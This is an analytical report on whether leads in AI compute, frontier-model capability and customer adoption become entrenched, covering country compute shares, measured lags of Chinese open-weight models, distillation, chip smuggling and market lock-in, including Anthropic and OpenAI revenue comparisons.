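Chinese developers also try to reduce how much computing power they need. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), finds that they have responded to scarce compute with innovations of their own. Such innovations can keep a follower close to the frontier, but finding them also takes compute, and they do not increase the follower's share of chips.

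China's shortage of computing power will probably last until 2030. It is much less certain to last another ten years, because Chinese EUV machines could remove its main cause in the early or mid-2030s.

### The Europe 2031 forecast

Europe 2031 forecasts 300 gigawatts of AI compute worldwide in 2030 and 373 in 2031. The 2030 figure comes from the AI Futures Project, and the 2031 figure extends it with a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then flattens.

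The forecast includes a check against the supply of lithography machines. If there are about 700 EUV machines by 2031, they could make chips for another 780–870 gigawatts from 2026 onward. Half of that would be for AI, and those 390–430 gigawatts are slightly more than the forecast requires. Memory or packaging could still keep production below this level.

The forecast gives the United States about 70% of the total in 2031, China 15%, Europe just under 5% and everyone else 10%. Europe's figure comes from a list of existing and announced data centres, whose combined capacity would grow from 2.3 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to about 17.5 in 2031. Europe's share would peak at 8% in 2028 and then fall, because capacity would grow faster elsewhere. The forecast assumes that companies complete most of the projects they have announced.

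The American share is the most doubtful. For it to fall to 70%, other countries would have to receive more than 30% of new compute for several years. In the first half of 2026 they received 22%, and that share was falling.

### How fast a share can move

Europe 2031 also describes a more ambitious path on which Europe reaches 15% in 2031. The arithmetic below uses the forecast's figures to calculate how much harder this becomes with delay, but is not part of the forecast itself.

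If Europe's 2.3 gigawatts are 5% of the total, the world will have about 46 gigawatts at the end of 2026. Another 327 gigawatts by 2031 will bring the total to about 373. To hold 15% of that, Europe needs about 56 gigawatts, so it has to add about 54, or 16% of all new capacity over the five years.

If Europe instead stays at 5% until 2030, it will have 15 gigawatts that year. It would then need 41 more in a single year, which is 56% of the 73 gigawatts added worldwide.

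The same calculation works for any country. If its share of the stock is s₀ at the start and s₁ at the end, and the world's stock grows by a factor of g in between, the share of new capacity it needs is

a = (g × s₁ − s₀) / (g − 1)

The smaller the growth, the fewer new chips there are to compete for and the larger the fraction a latecomer has to obtain.

| Growth of the world's stock in one year | Share of new capacity needed to go from 5% to 15% | Share reached from 5% with 30% of new capacity |
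|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 22% | 20% |
| 2.2 times | 23% | 19% |
| 1.56 times | 33% | 14% |
| 1.25 times | 55% | 10% |
| 1.1 times | 115% (impossible) | 7% |

Slow growth in the stock of computing power delays changes in countries' shares but does not prevent them. Each year, the gap between a country's share of the stock and its share of new capacity shrinks by a factor of g, the stock's annual growth factor. A country with 5% of the stock that obtained 30% of new capacity every year would have about 22% of the stock after five years, even if the stock grew by only 25% a year. The existing stock therefore protects the leaders for a few years but not for ten. To keep latecomers out for longer, the leaders would have to continue obtaining most of the new chips.

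Replacing old chips makes the existing stock even less of a barrier. If owners replaced a fifth of their chips in 2031, they would buy chips for 133 gigawatts that year instead of 73. Europe would then need 33% of purchases to reach a 15% share, instead of 56%. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so a latecomer's share of computing power would rise faster than its share of gigawatts.

The task may be harder than 16% suggests, however. Europe 2031 expects most of the extra capacity to open only in 2030 and 2031, even if Europe decides in 2026, because large data centres take years to build. Europe would therefore need much more than 16% of new capacity in those years. Amazon's New Carlisle site cost about $32 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the 38 gigawatts that separate the ambitious path from the expected one would cost about $1.2 trillion. American companies might pay for much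 of this, but they would then own the chips, so Europe would host a larger share of the compute without controlling it.

### What latecomers could build

Several countries have announced data centres of a gigawatt or more. Europe 2031 lists 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, 5 in India, 4 in South Korea, 3.6 in Canada and 2.5 in Brazil. Together these make up about 6% of the 2031 total. In Europe, the largest projects are in France and Portugal. Some announced projects may not be built, and Epoch AI warns that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Even if they all succeed, each host will have a small share, and foreign developers may rent most of it.

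Abecassis and colleagues, 29 researchers and policy experts writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and other institutions, propose that middle powers develop frontier models together. They argue that the cost of serving users grows with the number of users, but the cost of training a model is the same however many countries share it. Members would pool compute, data and staff in a few central facilities. The researchers report that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and they hope to attract some of them home.

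The blueprint's cost estimates already look too low. It projected that the leading computing cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. New Carlisle cost $35 billion, although that figure may include buildings and power equipment, which the blueprint leaves out. According to the blueprint's notes, the projections are unreliable and other forecasts are many times higher.

Its schedule has also slipped. The blueprint counted on five European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, but Stan (2026), in *China's AI industry is moving from models to agents*, reports that they are now due in mid-2028. If their chips were as powerful as the average Nvidia chip of 2026, the five together would have the computing power of about 2 million H100s. OpenAI had nearly that much at the end of 2025, and it expects to have more than five times as much data-centre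 power by the end of 2027.

Abecassis and colleagues accept that their proposed partnership could not match American spending. They hope that new methods and a narrower focus would bring it close to the frontier, as DeepSeek managed with limited compute, and they argue that the data centres and trained staff would be useful even if the partnership failed. These are good reasons to pool resources, but not to expect the partnership to compete with the best American models.

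Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates that a group such as the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea would need about $500 billion over four years to compete at the frontier. He expects every six months of delay to add about $100 billion. That estimate averages $125 billion a year before any delay, well below the $220 billion that Amazon alone plans to invest in 2026. Such a group could afford it, but Leicht doubts that any finance ministry would pay, since the project has no clear way to earn the money back.

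The chips might be harder to get than the money. Leicht thinks the project would need about three million Nvidia Blackwell chips, roughly half of the AI chips Nvidia is expected to make in 2026. At $40,000 each, they would cost $120 billion. The US government could block the sale and could also cut off access to the American coding agents that the project's engineers would need at the start. Leicht considers such a project the only sure protection against dependence on American models, but he thinks it probably won't happen.

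## How quickly followers catch up with the leading models

Chinese developers, with a small share of the world's compute, have so far matched leading American models within months. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that competitive positions will soon be fixed. The evidence is limited, though, because the leaders keep improving, and a follower that matches their earlier models has not overtaken them.

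### How to measure a lag

Researchers measure a follower's lag by testing its best model, finding when a leading model first reached the same score, and counting the months between the two releases. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 fell just short of that score in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it on 18 November with 153.5. K2.6 was therefore about five months behind.

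Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average three months behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, it put the average lag since January at four months. It also reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, four months of progress should be worth about 4.7 points, but the measured gap averaged 8 points, which is as much as separates GPT-5 from GPT-5.5 and would take about seven months to gain.

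The two figures differ because the frontier advances in jumps. Gemini 3 Pro passed K2.6's level by almost two points, and that margin adds to the capability gap but not to the lag. The index of another testing company, Artificial Analysis, shows the same effect. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that, on that index, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches a closed model released 3.4 months earlier but scores 9 points below the best closed model.

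Each of these lags measures how old a leading model was when a follower matched it, not how long a follower will need to match today's leader. If a leader makes an unusually large advance, the lag will not fully reflect it until a follower has caught up.

### Why the estimates range from two months to ten

Followers are less far behind on tests they can prepare for. *How far behind are open models* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. It set score thresholds for each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model an open one crossed each of them. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to see.

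The WeirdML team suspects that developers of open models train on public benchmark questions or tune their models to them. Faulty hosting, which can lower scores, may also explain part of the difference, since evaluators often run Chinese models through outside companies to keep their questions secret.

Official American tests show a similar pattern. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It treated models like pupils sitting an exam, and estimated the ability θ of each model and the difficulty δ of each task together, so that the chance of success is

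p = σ(θ − δ)

with σ the same S-shaped function that METR uses. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found it eight months behind. V4 scored 96–97% on competition mathematics, close to the best American model, but only 44% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Across all subjects, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 13 times as high. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

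CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result, but it chose its benchmarks before it knew the scores, and its figure agrees with the WeirdML team's result on private tests. It also reported a shorter lag for the next strong Chinese model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December. Z.ai had claimed that the model matched much newer American ones in coding.

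The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks and several simulated computer networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on the short tasks and a nearly seven-month-old one on the networks. In 2025, AISI had found open models six to ten months behind. It regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

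More recently, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, released in August, six to seven months behind the leading models on Epoch's own index of cyber abilities.

| Evaluator | Models and subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight, general, to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight, general, January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| WeirdML team | Open-weight, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
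| WeirdML team | Open-weight, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months |

In the same month, a model can match the leaders on one test and fall far behind them on another. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking of Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. A week later, British and American government AI institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 reached step 17 on average in AISI's 32-step attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5.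 When asked to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, K3 never gained full control of the target, and the best American models did so about 20 times. Users vote for pleasant and useful answers to ordinary requests, and K3 may be as good as the leaders at giving those. The institutes' tests are more relevant to the strategic uses that make governments care about a lead.

### Seventeen changes of lead, all in one country

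The leaders often overtake one another. On Epoch AI's index, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. The table shows the highest scores in Epoch's data over seven months of that period.

| Released | Model | Developer | Score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 |
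| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.5 | 150.8–161.4 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 | 150.2–162.8 |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 155.3 | 152.4–163.1 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 | 153.1–164.2 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 | 155.1–165.4 |

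Most of these steps are much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so a different choice of benchmarks could have changed the companies' order. The changes of leader are better evidence that three companies are nearly level than that they keep overtaking one another. They still count against the strongest version of the claim, that one company will take a lasting lead, because none of the three had pulled clearly ahead with the models it released.

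The speed at which followers catch up does not show whether outsiders can join. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, while Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. (Epoch counts Google DeepMind as American, although it began as a British company.) By contrast, Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 describes the performance gap as "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). The article reports that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead in March and that each country has held the lead at some point since early 2025.

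A lead of a few per cent is compatible with a lag of half a year. Epoch's average gap of 8 points is only about 5% of GPT-5.5's score, but that percentage means little because Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 and 150 points to two particular models. The claim that China has held the lead, however, conflicts with Epoch's data. A continuing American lead is better supported, since Epoch combines dozens of benchmarks and CAISI's private tests also indicate an American lead.

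### Why followers are closer than their compute suggests

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). 80,000 Hours estimates that compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, which implies that a leader's effective compute grows ninefold a year. By a rough calculation, a follower with a tenth of the compute and all the leader's algorithms would then be ln 10 / ln 9 years behind, or almost 13 months.

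The measured lags are mostly shorter. A seven-month lag corresponds to a compute disadvantage of only about 3.6 times. Followers may make up some of the difference by concentrating their compute on a single model, and some of the difference may exist only on public benchmarks. They must make up the rest through imitation or better methods of their own.

Followers can catch up by reading research papers, reconstructing unpublished methods from what a company reveals, or just learning that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shape of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several developers released similar models within months, some using several times less training compute. Leaders already publish less, but rivals can still learn from a successful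 product which approaches are worth pursuing.

Large developers read DeepSeek's papers too, so they can also learn from followers. Epoch's essay argues that a method available to everyone doesn't narrow a tenfold gap in compute. Copying also takes time and money. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they evidently still have a lot to work out themselves.

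**Staff.** Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them, but the leaders can outbid most rivals. An early-career researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay in the United States. Higher pay and stricter secrecy at the leading companies would further reduce how much knowledge reaches followers this way, while visa rules that sent foreign researchers home would increase it.

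Better algorithms and chips make any fixed level of ability cheaper each year. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from a year earlier or less. Followers' models can also cost less to use. In AISI's tests, one long attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though V4 did not get as far. No government or company can stop followers from catching up this way while algorithms keep improving, but followers would benefit less if new methods worked only in very large training runs.

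### Distillation

Anthropic considers distillation one of the two main reasons Chinese developers keep up. It says they use thousands of fraudulent accounts to obtain abilities that cost American companies billions of dollars to develop, and it has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax by name. Anthropic quotes a former ByteDance researcher who called the practice a shortcut that spares Chinese companies from building their own data. It also cites a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" the industry depends on. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice.

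There is good reason to think that distillation works. Developers use it on their own models, and OpenAI's "mini" models are distilled versions of larger ones. DeepSeek's R1 can be distilled with about 4 billion tokens of output. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. When developers distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, the largest of them kept most of its ability and the smallest lost much of it:

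| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Anthropic's account is more doubtful on how much distillation explains. Epoch AI's essay estimates that distillation makes a follower's compute several times as effective, which narrows a tenfold gap without closing it, and calls the evidence for this estimate patchy. Distilled models may also do well on the benchmarks they were tuned for and worse elsewhere. Reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, so a follower needs its own training environments and the compute to run them. DeepSeek has also invented efficient methods that other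 developers now use. Even Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, credits Chinese developers with world-class talent.

Kimi K3's results suggest that distillation copies some skills poorly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* proposes that distillation may explain why K3 was so weak at building attacks. This is plausible because the public versions of the American models have safeguards against misuse, so a developer copying them would get few good examples of such work. Moonshot's compute or its choice of training tasks could explain the result equally well.

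Developers can restrict distillation by detecting suspicious accounts, sharing information about them, or selling their best models only to vetted customers. Anthropic also wants Congress to declare distillation attacks illegal, and a House committee has unanimously approved a bill against them. A law would do little to stop a company in Beijing. Detection is difficult because a request for training data can look like any other request. Withholding the model works best but reduces the developer's sales.

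### Smuggled chips and rented data centres

Smuggling has supplied an estimated third of the compute in China. Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips, and a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres.

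Better-funded enforcement would reduce smuggling. Only a new law, such as the bill pending in the Senate, could stop Chinese firms from renting chips abroad. If Washington relaxed its export controls, these firms could buy more chips legally, and smuggling and renting would become less important.

Anthropic claims that closing these channels and stopping distillation could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. By the earlier rough arithmetic, a tenfold gap in compute would put followers about 13 months behind if their only remaining advantage were knowledge of the leaders' algorithms. If they had to rely on Huawei's chips, which will provide about 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, the lag would grow to between 18 and 21 months. Anthropic's range is plausible, but only if enforcement works almost perfectly and China does not concentrate its compute on one or two projects.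 Even then, the lag would be far less than ten years.

### Will the lags grow?

The main objection to this evidence is that the conditions that produced it are ending. Leaders have begun to withhold their best models, and followers may run short of compute just as AI research comes to depend on it more. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. According to Epoch AI's essay, the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

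Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is an early test of how quickly followers catch up when they have little chance to copy a leading model's outputs, because only selected partners received it. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that the short lags it had measured until then did not show that open models could repeat these jumps. In CAISI's tests of building attacks from known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57%, the two best public American models scored about 40%, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Kimi K3, released three months after Mythos Preview, scored 32% in the later joint assessment.

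GLM-5.3 came out a month after K3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. If Epoch's lag of six to seven months is counted back from the model's release, GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of early 2026, before the April jump. By then, followers had gone at least four months without matching Mythos Preview. That delay is within the normal range for Chinese models, so it does not yet show that withholding models lengthens the lag. A lag of more than a year behind Mythos Preview would be much stronger evidence.

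The longer record gives the reply only a little support. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that developers of open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, but only four months to follow o1-preview with DeepSeek-R1. The WeirdML team finds that the lag was shortest at the time of that release, in January 2025, and has since grown on both public and private benchmarks. Epoch's average lag also rose, from three months to four. In AISI's cyber results, the lag shrank between 2025 and the summer of 2026. Epoch's October figure is higher than AISI's lowest, but the two come from different tests.

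Data to late 2026 show followers trailing the leading models by roughly four to ten months, depending on the test. The lag in general ability has grown slightly since early 2025, but there is no sign of either convergence or a breakaway by the leaders. The data cover only released models.

A longer lag for open-weight models would not necessarily mean that China was falling behind, because Anthropic reports that Chinese developers increasingly keep their best models private, and Alibaba has moved in that direction. The difference between open and private models matters most to countries that build no frontier models. Any of them can currently download a model about half a year behind the frontier and run it on its own computers, and such models are now good enough for serious work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do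 many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue, whereas hardly anyone had used the earlier R1 for valuable work. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn newly published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Middle powers get these abilities without doing their own research, but only as long as a few companies, most of them Chinese, keep publishing their weights.

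## Whether an early lead in customers and adoption lasts

A company whose models nearly match the leading ones may still fail to win the leaders' customers. If businesses build their work around one supplier's models, that supplier could keep those customers, and the revenue that pays for its compute, even after a rival's models become better.

### How chance can decide a market

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that if a technology improves as more people adopt it, chance events early on can decide which of two competitors takes the market. He had set out the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In the model, customers arrive one at a time in an unknown order, choose technology A or B, and keep it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. A technology's value to a customer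 is this preference plus a benefit that grows with the number of earlier adopters.

Suppose a customer values their favourite of two technologies at 10 points and the other at 7.5, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds one point to its value.

| Customer | Prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Chooses | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 7.5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 8.5 | 10 | B | 0 |
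| 3 | A | 11 | 8.5 | A | 1 |
| 4 | A | 12 | 8.5 | A | 2 |
| 5 | B | 10.5 | 11 | B | 1 |
| 6 | A | 13 | 9.5 | A | 2 |
| 7 | A | 14 | 9.5 | A | 3 |
| 8 | B | 12.5 | 12 | A | 4 |
| 9 | B | 13.5 | 12 | A | 5 |
| 10 | B | 14.5 | 12 | A | 6 |

The eighth customer prefers B but chooses A, because A's larger number of users outweighs that preference. Everyone who arrives later chooses A too. A ends up with eight customers and B with two, although five people preferred each. If the same ten people had arrived in the order B, A, B, B, A, B, B, A, A, A, then B would have won by eight to two. If customers didn't benefit from earlier adoption, A and B would each have got five customers in any order.

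A customer who prefers B chooses A instead once A's lead exceeds the strength of that preference divided by the benefit each adopter adds. In this example the ratio is 2.5/1, so a lead of three is enough. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes this threshold as "a point of no return". Until one technology reaches it, each new customer is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. A's chance of winning from a lead of d is (d + 3)/6, which is 50% at the start, 67% with a lead of one and 83% with a lead of two.

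B could still reverse the result, but after the ten customers in the table it would have to offer 3.5 extra points to win a new customer who prefers B, and 8.5 to win one who prefers A. Each further sale of A adds a point to both figures. Arthur concluded that a small subsidy would not revive the losing technology, but a large one could drive out the winner.

Arthur's main industrial example is the car. Petrol cars gained a decisive edge over steam cars in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. Large manufacturers switched to petrol, which then improved through use. Arthur thought steam might have done as well with the same development. According to FindLaw, economists who write about lock-in usually mean that a market is stuck with something worse than an available alternative. But a competitive position can also be fixed when the leader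 has the best product.

Arthur's result depends on the benefits of adoption continuing to grow. If they level off, both technologies can survive. His customers also choose only once, whereas many AI customers can choose again every month, and developers often release new models. In the example, a new version of B worth nine extra points would win every customer, including those who had already bought A. So an early lead in AI lasts only if the advantages of having more customers exceed the improvement a rival's next model can offer.

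### What ties customers to an AI model

Some products become more useful to each customer as others adopt them. *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway gauge, which is more useful to a railway if connecting lines use it too. AI models have little of this network effect. As Furman observed, people don't need to use the same chatbot as their friends.

Customers' questions, corrections and complaints also help a developer train better models, and a newcomer has no such records. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026), an economist at the Bank of Italy, counts these data among the leaders' main protections. He leaves open how long that protection will last, because rivals may recover some of the data's value through distillation, which means training on the outputs of the leaders' models. But he doubts that distillation can reproduce the ability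 to do long tasks. A copied model learns from the original's successful attempts and gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. If it has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it will go wrong at least once in 63% of 100-step tasks (1 − 0.99^100).

How hard it is to switch models depends on how a customer uses them. A program that only sends text to a model and receives text back can often switch to another with a small code change. OpenRouter, an online marketplace, makes this easier by passing requests to models from many developers. An agent that works inside a company's systems is harder to replace, because the company has given it permissions and passwords, connected it to other software, and written tests around the behaviour of one model. Banks, hospitals and public bodies also need a supplier they can hold liable, so free model weights alone are not enough for them.

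Individual users seem to move easily between AI models. In a survey of 237 people for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% had used at least two models in the previous six months and 52.9% had used three or more. The respondents were unusually interested in technology, so the figures for the public are probably lower.

Businesses depend more heavily on their suppliers. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* reports on a poll of 500 American executives by the automation software company Zapier. According to the poll, 47% of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day. That figure is for a sudden loss, and a planned move over several months would be much easier. When Anthropic had to switch off its top models in the summer of 2026, teams that had prepared for losing a supplier barely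 noticed, according to one software executive, while the others scrambled.

### Anthropic overtakes OpenAI

OpenAI had the best-known product and by far the most users. In October 2025 it said that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Yet Anthropic's revenue, which was only a little over a third of OpenAI's in 2025, passed OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026.

The figures below come from Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* and Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026). A run rate is usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12. Figures marked † are unaudited. The rest are from annual accounts in a prospectus, which American rules require to be audited.

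| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $6 billion run rate † | $0.39 billion revenue |
| 2025 | nearly 3 times Anthropic's revenue † | $4.59 billion revenue |
| First quarter of 2026 | $5.7 billion revenue † | $4.8 billion revenue † |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion revenue † | $11.5 billion revenue † |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion revenue † | about $17 billion revenue † |
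| Latest run rate | almost $50 billion (September) † | $81 billion (November filing) † |

The companies count sales differently, which exaggerates Anthropic's lead. Anthropic's revenue includes sales through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and Reuters reports that OpenAI leaves such sales out. OpenAI had earlier told investors that its September run rate was approaching $70 billion, mainly because it was trying to match Anthropic's method. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to about $68 billion a year, so on that basis the two companies were roughly level in September. If the same adjustment applied in the spring, OpenAI's second-quarter revenue would rise from $6.7 billion to about $9.4 billion, still less than Anthropic's.

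Data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, also suggest that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

Anthropic's new lead doesn't look fixed either. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* links the slowdown to customers' dislike of several Claude models while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Most of Anthropic's customers pay by usage, so they can cut spending without waiting for a contract to end. Its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

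Existing customers have not been leaving in large numbers. The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier, including those who have since cut back or left, now spend nine times as much in total. Businesses may keep their current supplier for existing work and send new work to whichever model is best.

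Customer loyalty would give a leader only limited protection while the market is growing quickly. If the market triples in a year, a company that keeps all its existing work will have only a third of its former market share unless it also wins new work. If the market grows by 20%, it keeps 83% of that share. Loyalty would therefore protect leaders much more after growth slows than it does now.

Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, thinks quarterly revenue is the wrong measure. According to Asianet Newsable, he expects OpenAI's investment in compute to give it lower costs and a growing share of tokens. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but a company can sensibly give up revenue now to gain customers. This works only if those customers stay when prices rise.

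### Customers for cheaper open models

Customers have a stronger reason to switch to open-weight models, many of them Chinese, because these cost much less. Yet between May and September 2025, closed models still handled about 80% of tokens on OpenRouter. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models that reached about 90% of their performance. Customers evidently chose closed models for more than their benchmark scores.

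That changed in 2026. Taboga estimates the share of OpenRouter's traffic that went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Four American developers' closed models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four developers lost most of their share in six months, even though their own traffic nearly tripled. The remaining 77% includes American open models and smaller developers' closed models, so it does not measure Chinese models' share. OpenRouter's customers are also more willing to switch than most, since the service is designed for switching between models.

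The four developers would lose a much smaller share of revenue than of tokens. At 2025 average prices, their 23% of tokens would still bring in about 70% of the revenue if all other traffic went to open models. This helps explain how American revenues could rise sharply while cheap models took over most of the traffic. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also finds that closed models keep the more valuable work. More than half of open-model use was for role-play and storytelling.

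Some businesses have moved valuable work too. Lindy, a start-up, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. But users of open models can also be slow to switch. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service* (2026) found that, on one service hosting open-weight models, DeepSeek's older V3 and R1 still received more requests than the newer V3.2.

Chinese developers may struggle to profit from this demand. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the capacity to serve them. Other companies can host the developers' open models on their own chips, but those companies then keep much of the revenue. Chinese laws that require companies to cooperate with state intelligence also put off some customers, especially when a Chinese company would handle their data.

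Investors seemed to see K3 as a bigger threat to other Chinese developers than to American ones. From 15 to 17 July 2026, Z.ai's shares fell 35.1% and MiniMax's 17.1%, while Alphabet's fell 6.5% and Microsoft's 0.5%. The war between the United States and Iran and a wider fall in chip shares also moved markets that week, so the comparison is only suggestive. Taboga argues that large American companies are safer because they also have data centres, software and customer relationships. After the 1990s, software companies similarly survived free competitors by selling support and services around free programs. On this view, an early lead in models is less likely to last than a strong position in the businesses around them.

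### Earlier leads in technology

Older industries show how differently such leads can end.

| Leader | Period in the lead | How easily customers could switch | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese makers of memory chips | early 1980s to early 1990s | Easily, as the chips were standardised | Samsung overtook them |
| AltaVista, web search | mid-1990s to about 2000 | At no cost | Google offered better results |
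| Nokia, mobile phones | 1998 to 2011 | At the next purchase | Smartphones replaced its main products |
| Google, web search | early 2000s to the present | At no cost | Still in the lead |
| TSMC, the most advanced chips | about 2018 to the present | With difficulty, after redesigning the chip | Still in the lead |

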